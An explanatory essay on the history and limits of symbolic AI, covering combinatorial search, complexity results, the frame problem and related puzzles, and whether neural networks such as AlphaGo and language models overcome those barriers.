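# Why Symbolic AI Failed at Some Forms of Reasoning, and Whether Neural Networks Remove the Barrier

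## Hand-written and learned reasoning, and what counts as a limit

In symbolic artificial intelligence, people write down facts and rules, and a computer derives conclusions from them. This approach dominated AI research from the mid-1950s until the mid-1990s. A neural network instead consists of many simple arithmetic units governed by numbers that are set by training on examples. Neural networks are about as old as symbolic AI, but they overtook it only in the 2010s. They now underlie the language models that write software and prove theorems.

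Both approaches go back to the years around a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, for which John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence". IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes two camps. The symbolists went on to build expert systems, programs that encode the knowledge of a profession such as medicine or law, and had their best years in the 1980s. The connectionists began with Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a machine in which 400 light sensors fed about 1,000 artificial neurons. By the 1990s both camps looked like failures. Cheap computing and data on the web then revived connectionism, and in 2012 a network by Alex Krizhevsky classified photographs with an error rate of 15 percent in a contest where the runner-up's rate was 26 percent. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a history column in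 Communications of the ACM, the methods favoured from the 1960s to the 1980s used neither statistics nor probability, whereas a neural network is a statistical model.

The older programs failed on problems that needed long searches, on everyday exceptions to rules, and on common sense. Networks now handle much of this, and some people conclude that learned systems have no limit. Whether that follows depends on what stopped the older programs and on what counts as a limit.

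### Can Tweety fly?

Logicians have long used a small question about a bird named Tweety to study everyday reasoning. A symbolic system might answer it with three rules, which follow the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001):

- Birds usually fly.
- Every penguin is a bird.
- Penguins usually do not fly.

A user enters the fact "Tweety is a bird". In one inference step, the program finds the matching rule about birds, replaces "birds" with "Tweety", and adds "Tweety flies" to its stored conclusions. The people who wrote the rules decided what "bird" stands for, and nothing in the program connects the word with feathers or eggs.

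Now the user adds that Tweety is a penguin. The program can still conclude that Tweety flies, because penguins are birds and birds fly, but it can also conclude that Tweety does not fly, because penguins do not. It needs a policy for choosing between the two. Under a common policy, the specificity principle, the rule about penguins overrides the rule about birds because penguins are a particular kind of bird. The program then withdraws its earlier conclusion that Tweety flies. Classical logic does not allow this, because whatever follows from a set of facts still follows when more facts are added. Researchers therefore had to design new logics for this kind of reasoning.

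A learned system starts without any such rules. The smallest possible network is a single artificial neuron, here with two inputs. The first input is 1 if the animal is a bird and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if it is a penguin and 0 otherwise. The neuron multiplies each input by a number, called its weight, and adds the results. It then uses the formula 1/(1 + e^(−sum)) to convert the sum to a number between 0 and 1, which is its estimate of the probability that the animal flies. The weights start at random values, say 0.2 for "bird" and 0.1 for "penguin".

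Training shows the neuron examples with the right answers. For a penguin, the sum is 0.3 and the output is 0.57. The right answer is 0, so the error is 0.57, and a standard training rule lowers both weights by that amount, to −0.37 and −0.47. For a robin, the output is now 0.41 but should be 1, so the rule raises the "bird" weight by 0.59, to 0.22. It leaves the "penguin" weight unchanged because that input was 0 for the robin and did not contribute to the error. After this one pass, the estimate for penguins has dropped from 0.57 to 0.44, while the estimate for robins has barely changed. After about 150 more passes, the weights are near 4 and −8, and the neuron gives a robin about a 98 percent chance of flying and a penguin less than 2 percent.

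Larger networks train in much the same way. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes a network that reads handwritten digits. It takes the brightness of every pixel and outputs a probability for each of the ten digits. Training strengthens the connections that push towards the right digit and weakens those that push towards a wrong one, without anyone defining a loop or a stroke for the network.

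Both Tweety programs wrongly conclude that ostriches fly. The symbolic system has no rule about ostriches, so it applies the one about birds. The neuron receives the same input for an ostrich as for a robin, since both are birds and not penguins. To fix the symbolic system, someone has to write a fourth rule for ostriches, and then a fifth for emus. The learned system needs more examples and richer inputs, such as body weight and wing length, after which it may get emus right without anyone having mentioned them. It may also learn an accidental pattern in the examples and make errors nobody expected.

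A symbolic system is a program that reasons by applying rules written by people to symbols whose meaning people fixed. A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from weights adjusted by training on data or reward. The boundary is not clean. *Why GOFAI failed* (Millidge, 2023), whose title abbreviates "good old-fashioned AI", calls the usual distinctions murky and proposes to classify systems by whether human labour or machine optimisation built them. By that test, a system that learns from hand-designed features is partly symbolic. Other systems are deliberate hybrids, such as AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system cited by Scientific American, which combines a neural network with symbolic AI and reliably solves olympiad problems set for talented secondary-school students.

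A belief about intelligence in general made rule-writing a research programme as well as a way to get particular jobs done. Newell and Simon named this belief the physical symbol system hypothesis in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). A physical symbol system is a machine that holds patterns (symbols), combines them into larger structures, and runs processes that create, change, copy and destroy those structures. The hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough system of this kind to be generally intelligent. If Newell and Simon were right, researchers still had to find the right structures and rules. They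 presented the hypothesis as an empirical generalisation and accepted that it might be false. The later success of neural networks seems to count mostly against "necessary", since a single weight does not stand for anything in the way that the symbol "bird" does. That success does not show that a symbolic system could never have done the same.

### Proven limits, cost limits and unknown limits

A ceiling is a level of performance that does not rise with more effort of the same kind. People use "hitting a limit" in at least three senses when they talk about AI, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

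A proven limit is a task that has been mathematically proved impossible for a stated kind of machine. The best-known example is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. His proof concerns an idealised computer, the Turing machine. Extending it to every mechanical method requires assuming Church's thesis, which equates an informal idea of computation with a precise mathematical one. The evidence for the thesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains, is that many independent attempts to define computation have arrived at the same class of functions. Some other limits are proved only by assuming an unproved conjecture, which is then part of the result.

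A task faces a resource limit when it is possible in principle but the time, labour or computing it needs grows too fast to be practical. This depends largely on whether the growth is polynomial or exponential. Let n be the size of a problem, such as the number of cities on a route. Polynomial growth follows a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth follows a formula like 2ⁿ, which doubles each time n increases by one. The table compares a method that takes n² seconds with one that takes 2ⁿ seconds, using values from *Complexity* converted into everyday units.

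| Size n | n² seconds | 2ⁿ seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | under 2 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 7 minutes | 12 days |
| 30 | 15 minutes | 34 years |
| 50 | 42 minutes | 36 million years |

Faster hardware helps little with the right-hand column. A computer a thousand times faster lets the n² method handle problems about thirty times as large in the same time, but lets the 2ⁿ method handle problems only about ten units larger. Exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets longer or larger is called combinatorial explosion.

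A standard case is the travelling salesman problem, which is to decide whether a round trip through every city on a list can stay within a distance budget. The obvious method tries every tour, and n cities allow as many as n! of them (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). At a billion steps per second, 20 cities would take about 77 years. In 1962 Richard Bellman found a method that needs roughly 2ⁿ × n² steps, which cuts the time for 20 cities to under half a second. But the number of steps still grows exponentially, so 40 cities take about 20 days and 60 take about 130,000 years.

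Computer scientists sort problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. The class P contains the problems that some method solves in polynomial time, and is the usual, rough definition of "feasible". NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that fast. The salesman's problem is in NP, since adding up the length of a given tour is easy. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for everything in NP. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Esolang's *List of complexity classes* includes the sliding-car puzzle Rush Hour among the hardest problems in PSPACE. The problem is to decide whether a given board has a solution. The number of moves may grow very quickly as boards get larger, but a player only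 has to keep track of the current position and a count.

The claim that NP-hard problems have no fast method is a conjecture, because nobody has proved that P and NP differ, though most experts believe they do. NP-hardness also describes only the worst case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on complexity notes that some NP-hard problems are easy on average or on a large share of the instances that come up in practice, and that for some others a fast method is guaranteed to come within a fixed factor of the best answer. A program that may sometimes give a wrong or inexact answer can therefore be fast on some NP-hard problems, even if no fast program always gives the exact answer.

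An unknown limit is one that may exist but that no proof or experiment has located. One example is whether language models will stop improving as developers make them larger. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, describes internal measurements from OpenAI and Anthropic of how well successive generations of their models predict unseen data, and writes that improvements on this measure have accompanied advances in reasoning and mathematics. A few weeks earlier, Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, reported the opposite judgment from Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, that scaling is hitting limits. Even if prediction clearly stopped improving, other kinds of training could still make models more capable. Lorica points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came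 from reinforcement learning, which is training on reward.

### The argument from past success

The case for expecting no ceiling usually starts from the record. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes a popular version by Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Year after year, he wrote, sceptics had named something that deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) would never do, and had soon turned out to be wrong. His lesson was that "you should never bet against deep learning". Someone can follow that advice and still believe that a limit exists somewhere. The stronger conclusion needs a longer argument:

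1. Symbolic systems met fixed limits.
2. Learned systems passed those limits.
3. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on learned systems.
4. Therefore learned systems have no such limit.

The first two steps are mostly historical and can be checked against what particular programs did. But the word "fixed" adds a technical claim, that more effort of the same kind could not have helped. Millidge instead thinks symbolic systems were the best available in the 1980s because computing was so expensive that human labour was the cheaper way to improve performance, and that they lost their place when computing became cheap. If he is right, their limits came from the relative prices of labour and computing, and changed when those prices did. The word "passed" is also open to question, because a learned system that gives good answers on most of the cases people care about is valuable but does not change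 a worst-case result.

Step 3 is technical and depends heavily on what "comparable" means. No program, learned or hand-written, can solve the halting problem, so learned systems certainly have at least one limit. Mathematicians have also proved results about the transformer, the network design behind current language models, both when it answers at once and when it first writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Researchers who rely on scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's prediction error and its size, data and computing, disagree with the Stanford panel about whether a practical limit is already apparent.

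The last step is an inference that does not follow from the other three by logic alone. Moving from "nobody has found a limit" to "there is no limit" is reasonable only to the extent that people have looked hard in places where a limit would have shown up. Newell and Simon wrote of their hypothesis in 1976 that if it had limits, "they have not yet become apparent", and they attributed the pace of progress mainly to how few resources the field had received.

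## Search that grows too fast

Most early reasoning programs solved problems by search. The programmer supplies a starting state, a goal, and a list of operators, which are the permitted ways to change one state into another. In chess, a state is a position, an operator is a legal move, and the goal is checkmate. The program applies each operator to the starting state, then does the same with every result, producing a tree of states. A solution is a path through the tree from the start to the goal.

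### Three ways to search for a proof

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956. Its states were logical formulas and its operators were rules of inference. It worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove, looking for an axiom or an earlier theorem that would yield it in one step. If it found none, it generated intermediate formulas to prove first. They tested it on chapter two of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derive the basic laws of logic. According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems, one of them more elegantly than Whitehead and Russell had. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, instead of trying every possibility. *The Logic Theory Machine*, the RAND Corporation's report on the program, contrasts these heuristics with the systematic methods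 that computers ordinarily used.

The same researchers then built the General Problem Solver, which separated the search method from the subject matter. It compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks for an operator that reduces that kind of difference. If the operator does not fit the current state, the program sets a new goal of changing the state so that it does. In an example from *General Problem Solver*, the program has to turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". It first swaps the two halves, which puts R in the right place. The left half now contains "implies" where the goal has "or". The program considers one rule but rejects it because making the rule fit would be no easier than the original problem. A second rule turns "not-P implies Q" into "P or Q", and one more swap completes the proof.

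Resolution, which Alan Robinson published in 1965, needs only one rule of inference. The program concludes "B or C" from "A or B" and "not-A or C". To prove a claim, it assumes the claim is false and looks for a contradiction. Suppose it is given that every penguin is a bird and that Tweety is a penguin, and must prove that Tweety is a bird. It assumes "Tweety is not a bird". The rule about penguins, applied to Tweety, becomes "Tweety is not a penguin, or Tweety is a bird". Combining this with "Tweety is a penguin" leaves "Tweety is a bird", which contradicts the assumption.

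Combining statements becomes difficult when there are many of them. A hundred statements form 4,950 pairs. If one pair in ten yields a new statement, the second round begins with 595 statements and about 177,000 pairs. The third round has more than 150 million pairs, and almost all of the new statements are true but useless.

### Six moves ahead

If each position in a game allows b moves, looking d moves ahead produces bᵈ positions. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead (three by each player) produces 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, positions. A computer that examines a million positions a second would take half an hour to search six moves ahead, 26 days to search eight, and 87 years to search ten.

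A computer a thousand times faster can search only about two moves further, because two extra moves multiply the work by 35 × 35 = 1,225. Alpha-beta pruning finds the same result as a full search with less work, by skipping lines of play that cannot affect the result because one player already has a better option elsewhere. At its best, it needs only about 86,000 positions to look six moves ahead. But this requires examining the best move first in nearly every position, so the program needs a good estimate of which move is best. Even then, the work grows exponentially, and the program can search about twice as far as it could without pruning.

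### The Lighthill report and its critics

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) records the dispute that followed, combining his survey with four replies. Lighthill singled out one general cause of the field's disappointments, a failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

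He conceded that some programs worked, but thought that people had supplied the intelligence. The best chess programs played like a good English county club player. They scored positions with a formula built entirely from human knowledge of the game, and the computer contributed mainly speed. He admired Terry Winograd's program, which conversed in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, but expected the combinatorial explosion to keep it from being extended to a much wider world. A general-purpose problem solver seemed to him "as remote as ever".

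Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist, replied that AI researchers had known about the explosion for years and had developed heuristics because of it. He argued that it did not matter whether a person had supplied the heuristics, since learning how to express and use them was a scientific aim in itself. He thought nobody could yet know how far heuristics could go, but he accepted that there was no solution in sight for getting a program to create its own.

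In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy similarly complained that Lighthill treated the explosion as a recent discovery when the field had recognised it from the beginning. He also corrected the account of chess. Programs usually erred because they had not examined the right line of play, rather than because they had misjudged a final position, so choosing which moves to examine mattered more than the scoring formula. McCarthy bet £250 on better chess programs by 1978 and lost.

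The critics were right that Lighthill had found nothing new, but they had known about the combinatorial explosion without finding a way around it. His pessimism about general-purpose programs was justified for the rest of the century. His weakest claim was that dependence on human estimates was a serious setback for AI. It was a setback only if machines could not eventually make those estimates themselves, and he gave no argument that they couldn't.

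Funding for basic AI research in Britain "dried up quickly" (Bushell, 2025, *Brain boxes*), and the loss of confidence lasted almost a decade. The technical argument was only part of the reason. Internal conflicts divided Edinburgh's AI department, and both Edinburgh and Sussex wanted expensive American computers. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) uses archives to show that the council steered the supposedly independent report at the start, and that Lighthill had long believed that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. Official opinion had shifted by October 1982, when a review recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Roger Needham, one of the review's two writers, had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973. The cuts are therefore weak evidence of how hard the technical problem was.

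### What mathematicians later proved

Better evidence came from proofs about the methods. Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, studied the pigeonhole principle: if n pigeons occupy n − 1 boxes, some box holds at least two. To test a resolution program on it, one gives the program the opposite claim, that every pigeon has a box and no two share, and has it search for a contradiction. For ten pigeons and nine boxes, this claim takes 90 yes-or-no variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a box, and 415 statements. Ten of the statements put every pigeon in some box, and the other 405 forbid any two pigeons from sharing one.

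Haken proved that the shortest resolution proofs of such formulas grow faster than any polynomial in the formulas' length. Their length grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Later researchers extended his techniques to obtain exponential lower bounds on the size of resolution proofs (Cook and Pitassi, 1990, *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*). Better guidance cannot get around this limit, because even a program that chose the right resolution step every time would have to write out every step of the shortest proof. Haken's theorem does not rest on any unproved conjecture.

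The limit comes from resolution, however, since people can prove the principle in a line or two by counting. Haken's paper also notes that extended resolution, which lets a program introduce new symbols as abbreviations, has proofs of polynomial length. Such a proof removes the last pigeon and the last box. If another pigeon was in that box, it moves to the box the removed pigeon left. New symbols describe the resulting arrangement, which is the same problem with one fewer pigeon and one fewer box, and repeating the step eventually leaves two pigeons and one box. This small change of method helps where more searching by ordinary resolution would not.

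The rapid growth of search seems harder to escape this way in planning. STRIPS, a language developed for a robot called Shakey, describes a state as a list of conditions that are true or false, so thirty conditions allow more than a billion states. Each operator has preconditions, which must hold before the program can use it, and postconditions, which it makes true or false. Moving block A from block B to the table, for example, requires that A is on B and that nothing is on A.

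Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, showed that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, alongside Rush Hour. His proof turns each step of a computation with polynomial memory into a STRIPS operator, so that a plan exists exactly when the computation ends in "yes". A fast general planner would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. The result holds even if no operator has more than two preconditions and two postconditions. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) builds on Bylander's results to study operators with one precondition and one postcondition. Unlike Haken's theorem, Bylander's applies to every possible method, but it rules out a fast general planner only if P and PSPACE differ, which nobody has proved.

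Like NP-hardness, both results describe only the worst case. Bylander points out, for example, that a slightly modified version of the blocks problem is easy, because a program can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan is still NP-hard. He called his results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning", but he set aside methods that solve most cases and fail on some. Eiter (2024), in *Symbolic AI*, lists exploding search spaces among the early failures and then describes large later gains, including those of programs for solving logical formulas, which came from exploiting structure in the problems. But some problems are hard even in typical cases, and cryptographers construct such problems deliberately.

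### Estimating the distance to the goal

A heuristic makes search cheaper by indicating which states look promising. The best-known general method for using one is A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. For every state n it has reached, the program calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost of getting from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost from n to the goal. The program always continues from the state with the lowest f. If h never overestimates the remaining cost, the first complete path that A* selects is a cheapest one.

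Suppose a robot on an open grid can step north, south, east or west and must reach a square ten steps to the east. A search without an estimate spreads out evenly and examines all 181 squares within nine steps of the start before it is guaranteed to reach the goal. A* can use as its estimate, h, the number of steps that would remain if nothing were in the way. Every square on the direct line then has f = 10 and every other square has a higher value, so the search visits only the 11 squares on the line. If a long wall blocks the way, the estimate is too low and the search spreads out again. If h is zero everywhere, A* is no better than the search without an estimate.

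In 1973, Needham cited the Hart–Nilsson–Raphael theorem as one general principle about heuristics that researchers had found, though he doubted there were many more. The theorem guarantees the quality of A*'s answer but not its speed, since A* can still take exponential time if the estimate, h, is poor. It also gives no method for finding good estimates, which in 1973, as Lighthill observed, came from people.

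### AlphaGo

Go was hard for this approach because a typical position has about 250 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead means considering about 244 trillion positions, and nobody had written a good formula for scoring them. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

AlphaGo combined a tree search with two neural networks. The policy network gave every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it to predict the player's move in about 30 million positions from games between strong human players. The value network estimated the chance of winning from a position, so the search could stop long before the end of the game. DeepMind trained it on games the program had played against itself.

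The search repeatedly walks down the tree from the current position. At each point it picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + m).

Here Q is the average result of the move so far, P is its probability according to the policy network, N is the number of visits to the position, m is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves with a high P and shrinks for each move as the search visits it more. If all moves turned out equally good, a move with a probability of 40 percent would get about 400 of every 1,000 visits, and a move with a probability of 0.1 percent would get about one.

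The reduction can be very large. Suppose, for illustration, that the network concentrates the search on about five moves per position instead of 250. Looking six moves ahead then means searching 5⁶ = 15,625 positions, and searching the original 244 trillion positions would reach about 20 moves ahead. Faster hardware also becomes more useful. A thousandfold increase in speed adds just over one move of depth with 250 branches per position, but about four with five branches.

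This largely answers Lighthill's complaint that the intelligence in heuristics came from humans. AlphaGo still learned from human games, but its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play with only the rules and won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee. McCarthy had written that a successful Go program would certainly need to break a position into subproblems. DeepMind didn't program this step, although the networks may have learned something equivalent.

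A learned estimate can also lead the search to neglect an important move. In the fourth game against Lee, AlphaGo gave his move 78 a probability of about one in 10,000. It soon began to play badly and lost, probably because the search had spent very little time on a move the network rated so unlikely.

Learning thus made good play feasible in the positions that usually arise, but the search still grows exponentially, since five branches per position give 5ᵈ positions. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that for Go on boards of any size, under Japanese rules, no method can decide in polynomial time who wins from every position. AlphaGo does not contradict this, because it plays on a single board size and needs only better moves than its opponent's, not perfect ones. Learned guidance has the same limit in theorem proving, where later systems such as AlphaProof use it. A network that chooses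 which statements to combine may save a resolution program an enormous amount of work on ordinary theorems. But by Haken's result, the program would still need an exponentially long proof for the pigeonhole principle, unless it could switch to a different method of proof.

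## Stating what stays the same and what can go wrong

A program needs a description of what each action does before it can search for a plan. McCarthy wanted programs to deduce the effects of actions from general statements that people would write down once. This was hard even for simple actions, because much of what people know about an action is what it leaves unchanged and what could stop it from working.

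### Frame axioms

In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the situation calculus, a notation in which each action leads from one situation to the next. They tried to prove that a person could reach someone by looking up a telephone number and dialling it. The proof failed because their axioms did not ensure that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number. They called the general difficulty the frame problem.

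Suppose that a red block A is on block B, block C is on the table, and a program's only rule about moving is that after a robot moves x onto y, x is on y. The robot moves A onto C. The program can prove that A is now on C, but it cannot prove that A is still red, because the rule leaves open whether moving a block changes its colour. It cannot prove that C is still on the table either. Someone has to add frame axioms, such as "if a block is red before a move, it is red afterwards".

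Each frame axiom covers one action and one property that the action doesn't change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that M actions and N properties can therefore require almost M × N frame axioms. If 100 actions each change five of 1,000 properties, 500 of the 100,000 action-property pairs need a rule about the change, and the other 99,500 need a frame axiom. Adding one property, such as temperature, can require 100 more frame axioms.

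This growth is mild compared with the combinatorial explosion, since doubling both lists only quadruples the number of axioms. But people had to write the axioms, and every extra one gave a theorem prover more statements to combine. STRIPS avoids this work by changing only the conditions that an operator mentions and leaving the rest alone. Drew McDermott, a Yale computer scientist, called this the "sleeping dog" strategy, and most symbolic programs used some version of it. It works well when the program has a complete list of the facts that matter, but it does not explain why leaving the rest alone is safe.

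### Rowboats and teacups

A rule about an action also needs preconditions. McCarthy's example was crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and fit each other. Somebody can always add another condition, such as that the boat must not leak or that the river must not be frozen. This is the qualification problem. With enough labour, people could finish a list of 100,000 frame axioms, but the conditions for rowing across a river have no natural end. A longer list also makes the rule harder to use, because the program has to prove every condition before it can conclude that the boat will get across.

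The ramification problem concerns the indirect effects of actions. When a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard, its rule for this action changes the cup's location. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. It is better to add a general law that whatever is in a container moves with it than to mention spoons in every rule about cups. But this law conflicts with the sleeping-dog strategy, which would leave the spoon in the cupboard.

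Such laws can also create unstated preconditions, as McIlraith (1997) points out in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*. Take the law that a block has room for only one other block on top of it. If C is on B and the robot tries to put A on B, the law is compatible with C falling off, which is an indirect effect, and with the move being impossible, which makes an empty top a precondition.

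### Assuming the normal case

The default "birds usually fly" let a program conclude that Tweety flies without first ruling out every exception. Researchers hoped to treat actions the same way, with defaults such as "rowing usually works" and "properties usually survive an action". The second of these is called the common sense law of inertia. It needs a non-monotonic logic, in which new facts can cancel old conclusions.

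Raymond Reiter's default logic, from 1980, uses rules of the form "if A is believed, and B is consistent with everything believed, conclude C". When these rules conflict, the logic produces several sets of conclusions, called extensions. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) gives the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not, Nixon is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other. A program that accepts only what is true in every extension draws no conclusion about whether Nixon was a pacifist, which seems right.

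McCarthy's own method, circumscription, expresses inertia with a single axiom:

Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, result(a, s)).

One axiom seemed to have replaced nearly 100,000: if property f holds in situation s, and f is not abnormal with respect to action a in s, then f still holds after a. Circumscription then treats as few things as abnormal as the other axioms allow.

### The Yale shooting problem

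Hanks and McDermott tested this on a small case in which a person is alive and someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots them. Under the axioms, loading makes the gun loaded, and shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them, which is an exception to inertia. No axiom gives waiting any effect. Two histories satisfy the axioms with as little abnormality as possible.

| Moment | Sensible history | Absurd history |
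| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | alive | alive |
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun unloaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| Exception to inertia | the shot ends a life | the wait unloads the gun |

One can reach the absurd history by reasoning backwards. If the shot is normal, so that the victim survives it, then the gun cannot have been loaded when it was fired. It was loaded before the wait, so waiting must have unloaded it. This history and the sensible one each have one exception, so circumscription does not rule out either. We can therefore conclude only that the victim is dead or alive.

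Hanks and McDermott found the same failure in Reiter's logic and in one that McDermott had helped to invent. They also found that they could select the sensible history by letting exceptions happen as late as possible. This works for the gun but not in general. If a car parked in the morning is missing at night, the criterion implies that it vanished at the last possible moment. Their deeper objection was that a person had to know the right answer first and then find a criterion that produced it. The general-purpose logic therefore contributed very little, and they described the earlier confidence in it as "wishful thinking".

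### McDermott's recantation

McDermott drew the larger conclusion in 1987 in "A Critique of Pure Reason". He had been one of the logicists, who wanted to write down what people know as axioms before writing programs to use it. That plan made sense if most reasoning was deduction or close to it, but McDermott now wrote that "very few interesting inferences are deductions" and saw little alternative to starting with the programs.

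Colleagues published replies to McDermott. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, compared him with disillusioned Communists and defrocked priests, but conceded that McDermott was too reasonable for the comparison to fit. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, agreed with most of the criticism but still thought it was worth specifying knowledge before programming. He thought the logicists were wrong to suppose that a reasoner's beliefs determine what it should infer, because most valid deductions are a waste of time and which ones are worth making depends on what the reasoner wants.

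*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), a note in McCarthy's computer files, defends the logicists. It argues that the important question is which inferences deduction can usefully carry out, whether or not people make them that way. People could see that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles long before they could prove it, and other subjects had also taken many years to turn into mathematics. Further work in logic on the frame problem in its original form soon succeeded.

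### One axiom per property

In 1991 Reiter published a solution that needs only classical logic. Instead of writing an axiom for every pair of action and property, the programmer writes one successor state axiom for each property F:

F(result(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)).

Here γ⁺ lists the circumstances in which action a makes F true, and γ⁻ lists those in which it makes F false. So F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false. For the shooting problem, two such axioms are enough:

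- Loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ (Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ unload)
- Alive(result(a, s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s))

Loading makes the gun loaded, and under the axiom for "loaded", only unloading can empty it. Waiting is not unloading, so the gun stays loaded and the shot kills. The absurd history now contradicts the axiom, because in that history the gun empties without being unloaded.

With 1,000 properties and 100 actions, the programmer writes 1,000 of these axioms and 100 statements of preconditions. Most of the axioms are short, since few actions affect any given property. The programmer saves work by writing "if and only if", which guarantees that the list of causes is complete. If someone later adds an action that soaks the gunpowder, the axiom for "loaded" becomes false and has to be rewritten. The qualification problem also remains, because the program treats a short list of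 preconditions for rowing as complete.

The basic notation also cannot represent how long actions take, two actions happening at once, or events the program does not know about, according to teaching slides by Brachman and Levesque (2005). McIlraith solved the ramification problem only for laws of a restricted form, which is why her title includes "(Sometimes)". Other researchers have since extended the methods considerably, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved".

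### Knowing what is relevant

Reiter's method starts after someone has chosen the properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence*, designers usually choose a small set of features they consider important, much as a statistician chooses variables. Philosophers wanted to know how a machine could make that choice for itself.

Daniel Dennett illustrated the difficulty in 1984 with a story about robots. The first robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. It has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how the wagon's wheels turn, when the bomb explodes. They then teach a third robot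 to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. Its bomb goes off while it is listing thousands of things to ignore.

Jerry Fodor argued that no boundary drawn in advance could help, because anything a reasoner knows might turn out to matter, as in science. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Fast retrieval does not solve it. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but only after someone has thought of that pair. Relevance also changes with the task. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, it matters that the cup can now hold tea if the robot is making tea, and that the shelf is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. Rules for recognising the task would need their own rules of relevance, and so on. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used this regress to argue against symbolic AI.

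McDermott replied that people overlook consequences too, so a machine does not need a perfect boundary. Fodor answered that this does not explain where to put an imperfect one. Some writers thought the philosophers had changed the subject. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls their objections "merely superficially related" to the original problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the broad version is hard to distinguish from the problem of formalising common sense in general. That is a fair criticism of the name, but anyone who wanted a general-purpose robot had to deal with the broad problem, and successor state axioms did not help with it.

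### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. In a follow-up test by the company Opper AI, only five of 53 models reliably gave the right answer.

A STRIPS planner would get this right every time if someone gave it three facts: washing a car requires the car to be at the car wash, driving moves both the driver and the car, and walking moves only the walker. A language model does not need anyone to enter these facts for each question, but it has to use them on its own. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) connects the question with the frame problem because the answer depends on the car's location, which nobody mentions.

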